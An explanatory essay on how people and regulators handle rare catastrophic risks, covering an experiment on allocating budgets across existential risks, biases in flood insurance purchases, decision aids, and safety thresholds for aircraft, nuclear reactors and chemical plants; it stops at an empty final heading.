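An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) studies how people divide money between several such risks. Surviving one is of little use if another kills everyone, so the aim is to maximise the probability of surviving them all. If the risks are independent, that probability is the product of the probabilities of surviving each one.

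Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one danger and a 40% chance of surviving another, so its chance of surviving both is 1.6%. Raising the 4% to 9% increases the overall chance to 3.6%. Raising the 40% to 80% increases it only to 3.2%, although the improvement is eight times as large in percentage points. The overall chance is the product of the two, so the first change helps more because it more than doubles one of them, while the second only doubles the other.

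To find the best division of a budget, let sᵢ be the current chance of surviving risk i, and let aᵢ be how much spending the whole budget on it would raise that chance. If a share vᵢ of the budget goes to each risk, the overall chance of survival with three risks is

S = (s₁ + a₁v₁)(s₂ + a₂v₂)(s₃ + a₃v₃).

A little extra money for risk i raises S by a proportion aᵢ/(sᵢ + aᵢvᵢ), which equals 1/(cᵢ + vᵢ), where cᵢ = sᵢ/aᵢ. The first money should therefore go to the risk with the lowest c. Once its c plus its share of the budget equals the c of the next risk, further money should be divided equally between the two, and so on. If k risks receive money in the end, each should get

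vᵢ = 1/k + (average c of those k risks − cᵢ).

The table applies this rule to three invented risks.

| Risk | Chance of surviving it now | Chance if it got the whole budget | c | Best share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 1 | 75% |
| B | 45% | 75% | 1.5 | 25% |
| C | 75% | 90% | 5 | 0% |

With no spending, the overall chance of survival is 6.8%. Spending everything on B, which responds most to money, raises it to 11.3%, and an equal split raises it to 11.7%. The best division puts most of the money toward the gravest risk and raises the chance of survival to 13.8%.

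In the first experiment, 783 American adults imagined running an organisation with $100 million to spend on three risks. Each person worked through six of 120 problems. They spread the money too evenly. They gave more to the risks that responded well to spending, but too little to those that humanity was least likely to survive.

Elga and colleagues used entropy to measure how even each division was. Entropy is 0 when one risk gets everything and about 1.10 when all three get equal shares. The best divisions averaged 0.83, and participants' divisions were too even, averaging 1.03. If that figure comes from averaging several participants' divisions together, it may exaggerate the error, because divisions that each favour a different risk average out to a more even one.

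To measure the second error, the researchers fitted a simple model in which people consider the current chance of survival and the effect of spending separately. Participants gave the effect of spending about 80% of the weight that best matched the ideal divisions, but gave the current chance of survival only 27% of the corresponding weight. They had apparently not misunderstood the task as maximising the sum of the three chances, since that would have called for spending everything on the risk that responded most to money, and their answers did not fit that pattern.

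The errors persisted when Elga and colleagues described the problems differently. They told 797 new participants how much spending would raise the chance of avoiding each disaster, instead of how much it would reduce the chance of the disaster. They gave another 492 the factor by which spending the whole budget on each risk would multiply the chance of surviving it, which is nearly all the information needed to solve the problem. Neither group did better than the first (there were 2,072 participants in total). The multiplying factors also seemed to confuse people, since 59% of those who saw them failed an attention check, compared with about a third of the others. The researchers suggest showing decision makers complete budgets, each labelled with the total risk that would remain, but they did not test this.

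Many of these disasters were quite likely rather than low-probability, because current chances of survival could be as low as 1% and even the whole budget could not remove a risk. The second error almost disappears when every risk is small. If the chances of surviving two dangers are 99% and 99.9%, reducing either danger by 0.1 percentage points raises the overall chance of survival by about 0.1 points. The best policy is then to buy the largest reduction in risk per dollar.

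Spreading money too evenly can still be wasteful when the risks are small. But in the experiment, every dollar spent on a risk achieved as much as the last, and participants were told this. In practice, people usually take the cheapest precautions first, so further spending on the same risk achieves less and some spreading makes sense. The participants were also members of the public, and policymakers may do better.

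### Learning the wrong lesson

Experience could correct these errors, but people get little experience of rare disasters and can misread what they do get. Kunreuther and colleagues describe an earthquake simulation by Robert Meyer and Wesley Hutchinson in which participants could pay to protect buildings. Participants bought too much protection when it did not work, because they took the continuing damage as a sign that they had not spent enough. When it did work, they bought too little, because the lack of damage led them to think that earthquakes were not very dangerous.

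People may abandon a precaution that works because they see no damage and conclude that they don't need it. If a household has had no damage in the ten years since it built a flood wall, it should check how high the water has risen against the wall before deciding that the river is safe.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley study near misses, in which only luck prevents a disaster. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they found that people judged the manager of a space mission much the same whether the mission had succeeded or luck had saved it from failure. People who knew about earlier near misses also took more risks in a simulated Mars rover mission. In later work with Matthew Cronin, they found that near misses that highlighted how close the disaster had come could make people more cautious.

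A near miss should normally increase concern, so it is a mistake to feel safer because "we were fine last time". Suppose the household thinks that its yearly chance of flooding is equally likely to be 0.5% or 2%, and that, in either case, the river comes within an inch of the door five times as often as it floods the house. If the river then comes that close, the higher figure becomes four times as likely as the lower one. The household's overall estimate should rise from 1.25% to 1.7%, and the most it should pay for insurance from $5,670 to about $7,680.

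Kunreuther and colleagues also report that residents of flood plains often say they have just had their 100-year flood and so will not have another for a while. They may say this because they expect patterns in random events. Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events* that this expectation may also contribute to people underweighting rare events they learn about by sampling.

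### Short horizons, existing habits and other people

Precautions usually cost money now and bring benefits over many years, so people who look only a few years ahead buy too few of them. Suppose a $10,000 flood wall would halve a household's flood risk, saving $900 a year on average. At 5% interest, 30 years of those savings are worth about $13,800 today, but the first five years are worth only $3,900. Smoking is a real example of this short-sightedness. In a survey Slovic reports, more than 85% of adult smokers said they would not start again if they had the choice.

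Status-quo bias is the tendency to keep things as they are, especially when a choice is difficult. It leads households to keep insurance if they already have it and to go without if they don't.

Imitation can also make decisions better or worse. People who bought flood or earthquake insurance in the 1970s said their most important reason was that someone else had bought it. Copying well-informed neighbours is sensible, but many of the original buyers knew little about the risk or the cost of cover.

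### Do these rules of thumb work well enough?

These habits usually work, which is one objection to calling them errors. Kunreuther and colleagues accept this for routine decisions. Assuming that tomorrow will resemble today is a good way to predict the weather or the price of petrol, and a mistake does little more harm than getting wet without an umbrella.

The objection is weaker for rare disasters, because being right most of the time is not a good test of predictions about them. If the household predicts that each year will be like the last, it will be right in about 98% of years. But it will fail to predict nearly every flood, including the first, and the prediction matters only in flood years.

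Slovic defends feelings in a similar but limited way. He cites patients of the neurologist Antonio Damasio who had damage to part of the frontal lobes. They could still reason and calculate, but they had largely lost the ability to feel, and they made very poor decisions about their own lives. Slovic concludes that feelings guide people well when experience lets them anticipate how much they will like the consequences, and badly when the consequences turn out to be very different. Few people have lost nearly everything they own, so their feelings may be a poor guide to that risk.

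Some of the behaviour in this section is more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. Londoners who avoided the underground after the July 2005 bombings could not know whether more attacks would follow, and two weeks later four bombers tried to repeat the attacks and failed. So avoiding public transport for a few weeks was not obviously foolish. But cycling was a poor alternative, because cyclists in London died about 16 times as often per trip as underground passengers.

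## Ways of helping people decide about rare losses

In their 2002 paper, Kunreuther and colleagues say that a decision aid should lead people to choices that "they would deem appropriate after careful training" in decision analysis, and the right choice may differ from person to person. This goal is more demanding than selling more insurance. A campaign that frightened people about floods would probably increase sales, but these would include policies that cost far more than they are worth. If the household has logarithmic utility, a good aid would get it to buy flood cover at $2,500 and refuse it at $20,000. An aid that got it to buy at both prices would only have made it more cautious.

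This standard relies on people's own values, which only partly protects it from the charge of paternalism. Nobody can observe what an untrained person would think after training, so an adviser has to guess and may mistake their own preferences for the other person's. The training also has to teach some theory of choice. At a premium of $6,000, a household that learned expected utility theory would decline insurance, while one that learned Buchak's theory, with r(p) = p², would buy it. The charge is weakest against aids that only inform people, who can ignore the information, and strongest against compulsory cover, which is imposed even on people who would still refuse it after training. Kunreuther and colleagues warn that governments facing re-election may be as short-sighted as the people they want to protect.

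### Longer time frames

Broad bracketing means presenting a risk as its total chance over many years. For example, a 1% yearly chance of a flood is a 22% chance of at least one flood in 25 years. Kunreuther and colleagues report that managers take earthquakes more seriously when they hear the chance over the 25-year life of a plant. Sunstein (2002) reports in *Probability Neglect* that 90% of people in one study said they would not wear a seat belt when told that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip. A 1-in-100,000 chance of a serious accident per trip also sounds negligible, but over 40,000 trips, or about two a day for 50 years, it adds up to a one-in-three chance.

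Presenting a 1% annual risk as a 22% risk over 25 years addresses two errors: ignoring probabilities that seem too small to matter, and looking only a year ahead. Since both figures describe the same risk, a household that declines a policy after hearing the first and buys it after hearing the second must be making a mistake in one case, but we can't tell which from the change of mind alone.

Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, tested the method in six online experiments. In the first, participants started each round with $95 and chose between a certain loss of 45 cents and a 1% chance of losing $45. Some read the chance of a loss in one round, and others read that the chance of at least one loss in 30 rounds was 26%. Later experiments described the same kind of choice as flood insurance. One participant in 100 played for real money. The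 table shows the results for the first round.

| Experiment | Participants | Took the sure loss, one-year odds | Increase with 30-year odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble with no story | 1,076 | 58% | 11.7 points |
| Flood insurance | 2,076 | 62% | 15.2 points |
| Flood insurance, losses carried over | 1,051 | 56% | 12.5 points |
| Residents of flood-prone counties | 1,019 | 72% | 5.7 points |
| Several time frames compared | 1,081 | 56% | 17.3 points |

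People often give stated odds less weight once they have lived with a risk. To test whether the effect would fade with experience, participants in these five experiments chose 15 times and learned after each round whether a loss had occurred. The effect stayed about the same size throughout, except among residents of flood-prone counties, for whom it disappeared in the round after a flood. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that this was because insured people tended to drop their cover at that point, and the 30-year figure had persuaded more people to insure. Fifteen rounds in one sitting are a much weaker test of whether the effect lasts than 15 years without a flood would be.

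How participants responded to price is a better test of whether they chose well. In the third experiment, a flood would destroy 35,000 of a participant's 95,000 "talers", the game's currency. The fair premium was 350, but some participants faced a premium of 1,000. A household with logarithmic utility and no wealth beyond its talers should pay at most about 436. Wanting cover at 1,000 would require a coefficient of relative risk aversion of about 4.3. The 30-year figure raised purchases about as much at the high price, from 43% to 57%, as at the fair price, from 53% to 66%.

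One reason may be that participants saw the chance of a flood over 30 years next to the premium for only one year. A fairer version for the household would show that 25 years of cover at $2,500 a year costs $62,500, that the chance of at least one flood in that time is 22%, and that the average loss is $45,000.

People also adjust too little for the length of the period over which a risk is stated. In the sixth experiment, 2,303 people read a total probability over either 10 or 200 years and made one choice. Raising that probability from 1% to 87% increased purchases by about 34 percentage points when the period was 10 years and 17 when it was 200, so people took some account of the period. But for totals below 50%, they behaved much the same with either period, although a 10% chance over 10 years means a yearly risk 20 times higher than a 10% chance over 200. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest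 describing a 0.1% yearly risk as 18% over 200 years, which might attract attention but covers far longer than anyone owns a house.

Shorter periods seem to work nearly as well. A five-year figure raised purchases by 14.1 points, and the further increase from longer periods was not statistically significant. But with the five-year figure, purchases dipped in the sixth round, apparently because some people who had seen no flood by then thought the danger had passed.

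Giving people both the one-year and the 30-year figure is probably the most honest format. Averaged over all 15 rounds, 65% of residents of flood-prone counties bought cover when they saw only the one-year figure, 68% when they saw both and 70% when they saw only the 30-year figure. Chaudhry and colleagues conclude that the 30-year figure partly informs people and partly skews their choices. The differences are small, and they probably look more certain than they are because the analysis treats each person's 15 choices as separate observations.

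### Comparisons, frequencies and training

Longer time frames help little if people cannot tell one small probability from another. Sunstein describes experiments in which people would pay about the same for insurance whether the risk was one in 100,000, one in a million or one in 10 million. Each person saw only one of these figures. Seeing two figures together does not always solve the problem. In another study, people would pay only 20% more to reduce their risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000.

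The insurance experiments come from *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman, 2001), which also tested whether comparisons with familiar dangers, such as fatal car accidents, helped people judge the safety of chemical plants. People needed fairly rich context to tell low probabilities apart, in particular several scenarios placed along a probability scale, so that they could draw on their own feelings about each one.

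Such a scale is easy to build and to misuse. *Appendix B Tables List*, part of a manual on explaining the risks of chemical plants, gives the yearly risk of death in the United States as 240 in a million from motor vehicle accidents and 62 in a million from falls. The household's flood would be at 10,000 in a million, which shows that it is not a remote risk, but the comparison doesn't measure how bad a ruined house is relative to a death. The Open University's *Communicating risk* similarly compares the chance of a British nuclear power station releasing radiation that kills 100 people with a cyclist's chance of dying on a 10-mile ride. The probabilities may match, but the radiation release kills a hundred times as many people. The page's analogies, such as 30 seconds in a year for one in a million, avoid this problem because they describe only the probability.

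According to the manual, comparing a plant's risks with those of smoking or driving without a seat belt seldom works for plant managers, even when the figures are correct. Its chapter *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons* adds that a reassuring comparison will seem misleading if the manager appears to have already decided that the risk is acceptable.

Stating a probability as a frequency also makes it more concrete. "Ten houses in every 1,000 flood each year" gives a household something to picture, unlike "1%". Kunreuther and colleagues recommend this format for very small probabilities. But picturing flooded houses may affect people's emotions as well as their understanding, so an increase in purchases alone would not show that the format had helped them decide.

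Training comes closest to the standard because it gives people some of the knowledge the standard assumes they have. Kunreuther and colleagues cite work by Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett (1986) in which statistical training improved people's decisions, at least in the short run. But Kunreuther and colleagues call the evidence on training for high-stakes decisions "largely anecdotal" and point out that many people know probabilities matter but cannot process them well. Bradt's *Comparing the effects of behaviorally informed interventions on flood insurance demand* (2019) surveyed 331 people to compare a short statistics lesson with an informational message and an emotional one. In Wharton's *Leveraging Behavioral Science to Close the Flood Insurance Gap*, Bradt concludes that such measures could do a lot to increase cover, but the survey measured only what participants said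 they would pay.

### One message, different listeners

Schade and colleagues found that some people would pay nothing for insurance while others would pay far too much, and all these messages reach both groups. Stating the risk over 30 years may correct the first group's neglect but increase the second group's fear. If the first group starts buying insurance and the second pays even more, average demand rises although the second group is choosing worse.

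Reassurance can fail in the same way. Sunstein cites studies in which discussing a tiny risk made people more concerned, even when the discussion was mostly credible assurances that harm was extremely unlikely. He suggests a government trying to calm people may do better to change the subject, and one trying to raise concern should describe the worst case instead of giving statistics. Both tactics may work, but they bypass people's judgment of the probability, so they meet the standard only if the government already knows what each listener should do. Mistakes do harm, and Sunstein and Zeckhauser give the example of children who miss Halloween because of extremely rare reports of razor blades in sweets.

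Advisers can reduce the problem by asking people what they would pay, and only then choosing a message. Someone who offers $50 for the household's policy may need to hear the chance of a flood over 25 years, while someone who offers $30,000 needs to hear that there is a 99% chance of no flood this year.

### Default cover

One way to counter inertia is to change the default. In *Default options and insurance demand*, Robinson, Botzen and colleagues (2021) asked 1,187 homeowners in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom to imagine a new home with a 1-in-1,250 yearly chance of flooding. Half could add flood cover to a fire and burglary policy, while the rest had a policy that already included flood cover and could remove it. The cover cost €64 a year, or £56 in the UK, equal to the expected loss, so a risk-averse owner who could afford it had good reason to buy.

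Including flood cover by default raised purchases by 17 to 18 percentage points in the Netherlands but had no overall effect in the UK, where people have more experience of floods and flood insurance. It did raise purchases among British homeowners who were highly risk averse and among those who reported no experience of floods or flood insurance. Robinson and colleagues attribute about a third of the Dutch effect to homeowners who already had the cover thinking more about how much they would regret being without it and less about its price. The choices were hypothetical, but real ones seem to follow a similar pattern. More drivers had the right to sue for pain and suffering in Pennsylvania, where standard car insurance included it, than in New Jersey, where it did not.

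Making insurance the default means that people who do nothing end up insured, though it does not reduce their inertia. This is an improvement for those who would want the policy on reflection. But a household that would have declined because it needed the money for something else has to either pay the premium or cancel. Some people may also see the default as pressure and opt out in protest.

### Longer contracts

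Multi-year policies are meant for people who insure after a flood and cancel after a few dry years. According to *Single-Year and Multi-year Insurance Policies in a Competitive Market*, these policies fix the annual price and do not allow cancellation at the end of each year. With annual policies, the insurer can raise the price or withdraw.

Many people like the idea of multi-year insurance. Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan (2015), in *Demand for fixed-price multi-year contracts*, ran a two-period game about hurricane damage with real money. At fair prices, more than five times as many people chose the two-period policy as the one-period policy. In a similar experiment, Dudek, Ulm and Noy (2021), in *Demand for Multi-Year Catastrophe Insurance Contracts*, found that two-year contracts accounted for almost half of the insurance periods. However, the yearly chance of disaster was 10%, and two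 years is too short to show whether a contract would stop people from cancelling after a decade without a flood.

A long contract also commits people whose circumstances change. If the household loses an income in the third year, it still has to pay $2,500, although cancelling might then be the right choice. The cover can also become too small if the house rises in value. In the experiment by Dudek and colleagues, the house had a 50% chance of rising in value after the first year, but many participants would not pay to have it revalued, even at a heavily subsidised price. A policy that adjusted the insured amount automatically would avoid this problem.

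### Help with the cost

None of these aids helps people afford insurance, and there is evidence that price affects whether real households keep it. In *Mismeasuring Risk*, Mulder (2021) compared American policyholders who had first bought flood insurance at about the same time but faced different prices at renewal, and found that a 1% increase in the premium reduced renewals by 0.17 percentage points. The federal programme began matching its prices more closely to flood risk in 2021, and Bloomberg Government's *Poorer Americans Dropped Federal Flood Insurance When Rates Rose* (2025) reports research confirming fears that this would lead poorer households to drop their insurance. Dudek and colleagues found in an experiment that charging only 40% of the fair premium did not increase purchases, but participants in such experiments do not have to leave a bill unpaid to buy the policy.

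The timing of a premium can matter as well as its size. In *Time vs. State in Insurance*, Casaburi and Willis (2017) ran a randomised trial with contract farmers in Kenya. The company that bought their crop offered them insurance and deducted the premium from their earnings at harvest. Casaburi and Willis conclude that having to pay upfront helps explain why few people insure, especially among the poor. Teaching probability would not help a farmer who already wants insurance but has no cash until harvest.

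Loans apply the same idea to physical protection. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest adding the cost of a measure such as storm shutters to the mortgage and giving the owner a long-term discount on insurance. For the $10,000 flood wall that halves the household's risk, a 30-year loan at 5% would cost about $650 a year. If the insurer then halved the $2,500 premium, the household would save $1,250 a year on insurance and be about $600 a year better off after loan payments, starting in the first year. This would help households that look only a year ahead or lack savings. It would do little for an uninsured household that ignores the flood risk, because it would take on a new payment and get no discount. Kunreuther and colleagues called for controlled trials of such incentives because it was still unclear how well they work in practice.

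Subsidies for everyone make insurance affordable but hide the risk, because a low premium makes a place seem safe. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Study finds FEMA's new flood insurance pricing improving risk signals, reducing coverage* describes a proposal to keep prices matched to the risk and help only low- and moderate-income households.

### Compulsory cover

Compulsory insurance protects people even if they never think about the risk, but it doesn't help them decide. British mortgage lenders require flood cover. Robinson and colleagues report that about 95% of British homeowners have it, but only 39% of their British sample said they did, so many owners are probably insured without knowing it.

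In the United States, lenders require flood insurance for many homes inside officially mapped floodplains. Mulder found that when new maps moved homes into a floodplain, the share with insurance more than doubled within two years, compared with homes that stayed outside. That increase came from both the requirement and the news that the home was at risk, so it does not measure the effect of the requirement alone.

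The best argument for compulsory flood insurance may be that uninsured homeowners can leave part of their losses to others, rather than that they are biased about the risk. *Understanding the Role of Home Equity in Flood Insurance Demand* (2024), from the US Office of Financial Research, finds that people are less likely to insure if they can default on their mortgage. Suppose a family has $50,000 in total, of which $30,000 is its share of a heavily mortgaged house. If a flood destroyed the house and the family could walk away from the loan, it would lose $30,000 and the lender would bear the rest. With logarithmic utility and a 1% annual risk, full cover would be worth only about $460 a year to the family, so it would be right to refuse a $2,500 policy, and better information would not change its decision. A mandate would protect the lender and the taxpayer at the family's expense.

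A mandate to buy flood insurance also depends on accurate flood maps. Weill (2023) found that the maps the US government updated after Hurricane Katrina wrongly left five million properties out of high-risk zones, mostly in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents. The updates reduced the number of people with insurance. Owners outside the zones did not have to buy it and also received an official signal that they were safe. Weill estimates that correcting the maps could be worth $20 billion a year.

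## How organisations and regulators set limits on rare disasters

In the United States, the legal threshold for compulsory flood insurance is a 1% yearly chance of flooding, as shown on official flood maps. Regulators of aircraft, reactors and chemical plants also set thresholds, usually at much lower probabilities, but they use them to limit the risk itself.

### Aircraft: one in a billion per flight hour

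*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for makers of large aircraft, classifies system failures by how much harm they would do. The FAA allows a lower probability for more harmful failures.

| Class of failure | Example of its effect | Highest probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
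| Major | Passengers in distress, perhaps injured | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few people seriously hurt or killed | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The last figure dates from the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and attributed about 10% of them to aircraft systems, which gave a target of one per 10 million flight hours for systems. Because adding up the probability of every possible system failure would have been impractical, they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the target, or one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA keeps the figure because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record.

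A limit of one in a billion per flight hour can still allow accidents across a large fleet. A thousand aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours. A single failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 9% chance of occurring in that time, and 100 such conditions would cause about nine accidents. The FAA says that its figures are not goals for the accident rate.

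It also does not accept a calculation alone. The manufacturer must show that no single failure could be catastrophic, with narrow exceptions, such as a failure that is physically implausible. One reason for caution is that backups can fail together. Suppose each of two flight computers has a 1-in-100,000 chance of failing during a one-hour flight. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is one in 10 billion, well within the limit. But if one in every 1,000 failures of the first computer has a cause that also disables the second, such as a fire, the chance is about one in 100 million, ten times the limit.

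The limits roughly follow expected utility theory if a catastrophic failure is 100 times as bad as a hazardous one, since the two classes then contribute equally to the expected loss. But they are the same for an aircraft with 40 passengers as for one with 400, and they don't depend on the cost of further safety. The ban on single failures is closer to maximin, because engineers have to consider what happens if a part fails, however reliable it is.

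### Reactors: core damage and "credible" events

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) based its 1986 safety goals on harm to people. One is to limit a nearby resident's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident to 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. If other accidents kill about 5 people in 10,000 each year, the limit for the reactor is 5 in 10 million a year.

Deaths that rare are hard to use as a design target, so the NRC also has goals for events earlier in an accident. An NRC (1997) staff paper gives target frequencies of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for damage to the reactor core and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release of radiation. A plant that meets the second target also meets the health goal if a release would give a nearby resident no more than a 5% chance of dying.

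A hundred reactors that each only just met the core damage goal would together have about a 1% yearly chance of core damage, the same as the household's chance of a flood. Most core damage accidents should not cause a large release, but the total risk a country accepts depends on how many reactors it has as well as the limit for each one.

Both figures still matter in a proposed overhaul of the NRC's rules. According to *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, operators could use risk calculations to justify certain changes to a plant. Each change would have to add less than 5 in 10 million to the yearly chance of core damage, and the total would have to stay below 1 in 10,000. The cap on the total would stop an operator from dismissing hundreds of small increases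 one at a time, which a limit on each change alone would allow.

The same proposal includes a version of small-probability discounting. A presidential order of May 2025 directed the NRC to focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". Draft guidance therefore sorts accidents by the frequency of the initiating event, such as a burst pipe or an earthquake. Applicants must use deliberately pessimistic assumptions if the event has a yearly frequency of at least 1 in 10,000. They may use realistic assumptions if the frequency is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and they generally need not analyse events less frequent than that.

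The NRC's proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, says the thresholds would make reviews more consistent and reduce unnecessary conservatism about rare events. It says counting initiating events instead of whole accident sequences would also spare applicants a full risk assessment.

These are practical reasons for saving effort, and they do not show that the ignored events are harmless. Forty initiating events, each with a yearly frequency of 1 in 2 million, have a combined frequency of 1 in 50,000, which is 20 times the cut-off. Whether a risk falls below the cut-off can therefore depend on how events are grouped, which the draft guidance covers. The guidance also requires applicants to allow for uncertainty in the frequencies, which makes it harder to dismiss an event based on an optimistic estimate.

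The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supports the approach but suggests adding limits on consequences within each class of event. It also questions the assumption that any plant that complies with the existing rules has enough independent layers of protection. The assumption holds for the large water-cooled reactors the NRC wrote those rules for, but not obviously for new designs with little operating experience.

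Another US framework for new reactors relies more on total risk. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) reports that applicants must use comprehensive risk metrics to show an appropriate level of safety in accidents outside the standard set used in design. A Nuclear Innovation Alliance paper, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), calls such rules risk-informed, as opposed to deterministic rules, which ignore how likely an event is.

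### Britain: three regions of risk

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) first set out its approach in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* and extended it to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The approach divides risks to individuals into three regions.

| Region | Yearly risk of death | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk almost regardless of cost |
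| Tolerable | Between the other two regions | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Follow up-to-date good practice |

HSE judged a risk of 1 in 1,000 to be about the most that any large group of workers could tolerate for much of a working life. The limit for the public is ten times lower because others impose the risk on them. A risk of 1 in a million is very small compared with the ordinary risks of life. Risks this small get less analysis, but HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* explains that operators of major chemical sites must still show that the standards they follow are current and relevant. ("ALARP" stands for "as low as reasonably practicable".)

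In the middle region, an operator may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a barrier would halve a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 20 people. Over 30 years it would save 0.03 lives on average, worth £60,000 at £2 million per life. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the barrier if it cost more than that. If "grossly disproportionate" meant more than twice the benefit, the operator would have to pay up to £120,000. Buchak's theory with r(p) = p² also doubles the weight of a small chance of the worst outcome, but HSE's rule applies to the cost of precautions and doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to risk.

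So the framework mixes several normative theories. It resembles expected utility theory in the middle range, but with extra weight on safety. The upper limit protects each person from a high risk, even if society as a whole would gain from imposing that risk.

The meaning of "grossly disproportionate" is now in dispute. The UK Government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) blamed an overly conservative culture for disproportionate decisions and recommended that the government, instead of individual regulators, set the national standard for tolerable risk. In March 2026 the government said it would set up an independent panel on how the nuclear industry interprets the framework. Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* says that the panel was due to report by June 2026 and that the government would define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation.

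### Plotting frequency against deaths

A limit on each person's risk does not distinguish between an accident that kills one person and an equally likely one that kills a thousand. Regulators who want to treat these differently use a frequency-consequence curve, which shows how often accidents kill at least a given number of people. A plant passes if its whole curve lies below a limit line.

HSE gives only one point for such a line, so it doesn't specify how steep the line should be. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its yearly frequency is above 1 in 5,000. Official estimates from the 2000s put about 50 of some 1,400 major hazard sites in Britain above that level. The safety consultants Burnup and Smith note that the 2001 document clearly defines the limits for individuals but gives only guidance on accidents with many deaths.

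The table compares two lines. The first, 0.01/N, passes through HSE's point. The second, 0.1/N², tightens faster than the number of deaths rises.

| Deaths, at least | Limit of 0.01/N a year | Limit of 0.1/N² a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

On the first line, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, which counts every death equally. On the second, it must be 100 times rarer, which treats 1,000 deaths as 100 times as bad as 100 deaths. In expected utility theory, the second line therefore expresses risk aversion about the number of deaths.

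This aversion can lead to more deaths. Suppose a company can store a chemical in one large depot, with a 1-in-1,000,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people, or in ten small depots, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 100. The large depot breaks the steep limit, while each small depot just meets it. But the small depots together would kill an average of 0.01 people a year, ten times the large depot's 0.001. The regulator could avoid approving the ten-depot plan by applying the limit to all ten together, but would then have to decide which sites to group.

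There are still two good arguments for a steep line. First, a very large accident may overwhelm hospitals or destroy a community, so the harm can grow faster than the death toll. Second, a steep line limits how much fat tails add to expected deaths. If a plant's curve lies exactly on the first line, accidents that kill 10 to 100 people cause about 0.023 deaths a year on average, and so do those that kill 100 to 1,000 and those that kill 1,000 to 10,000. The total therefore depends on the largest accident anyone thinks possible. On the steeper line, each tenfold range adds a tenth as many deaths as the one before, so the largest accidents add little to the total.

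### Cost-benefit analysis in US agencies

US agencies often have to compare the costs and benefits of a proposed regulation, following a White House guide called Circular A-4. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, a paper for the Institute for Law & AI, Phillips-Robins (2022) argues that agencies neglect the largest risks. Some of the government's climate models left out extreme warming. In their public regulatory analyses, agencies had never tried to put a value on preventing bioterrorism, reducing the risk of pandemics or regulating misaligned AI.

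According to Phillips-Robins, the Supreme Court has let agencies treat small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero in some circumstances. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), for example, it let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no radiation. The NRC had acknowledged the uncertainty and had deliberately overstated other releases in the same analysis. The decision therefore permits an agency to use zero as one openly explained assumption among several, but doesn't establish that zero is the best estimate.

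Phillips-Robins makes three proposals. An amended Circular A-4 would set out how agencies should analyse catastrophic risks. A set of non-binding principles would encourage agencies to keep a register of such risks and not to dismiss one just because its probability is below an arbitrary threshold. An executive order would require relevant agencies to report each year on the probability and size of these risks and on plans for reducing them.

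The amended circular would keep cost-benefit analysis and reject the precautionary principle. Sunstein objects to the principle because every option carries some risk. Phillips-Robins adds that maximin cannot help choose between pandemic policies, because none of them rules out the worst case.

Supporters of precaution reply that some probabilities are unknowable. Phillips-Robins repeats Friedman's answer that every choice implies a probability. For example, an agency that spends $10 million to remove a possible $10 billion loss acts as if the chance of that loss were at least 0.1%. But this does not help the agency much, because it still has to judge whether 0.1% is reasonable.

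The proposals also require an argument in words whenever the numbers rely on a tiny chance of an enormous effect, because such estimates are often wrong. Suppose the true effects of a type of programme follow a normal distribution around zero, with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved, and that the typical error in an estimate is as large as the estimate itself. After a claim that a programme will save x lives, the best estimate is

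x × 100² / (100² + x²).

A claim of 100 lives saved then supports an estimate of 50, a claim of 1,000 supports about 10, and a claim of a million supports 0.01, so larger claims soon lower the estimate. But this result depends on true effects having a thin-tailed distribution. Phillips-Robins also points out that pandemic death tolls have a fat tail, so a very large claim about preventing a pandemic deserves much less discounting.

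### When the calculation itself may be wrong

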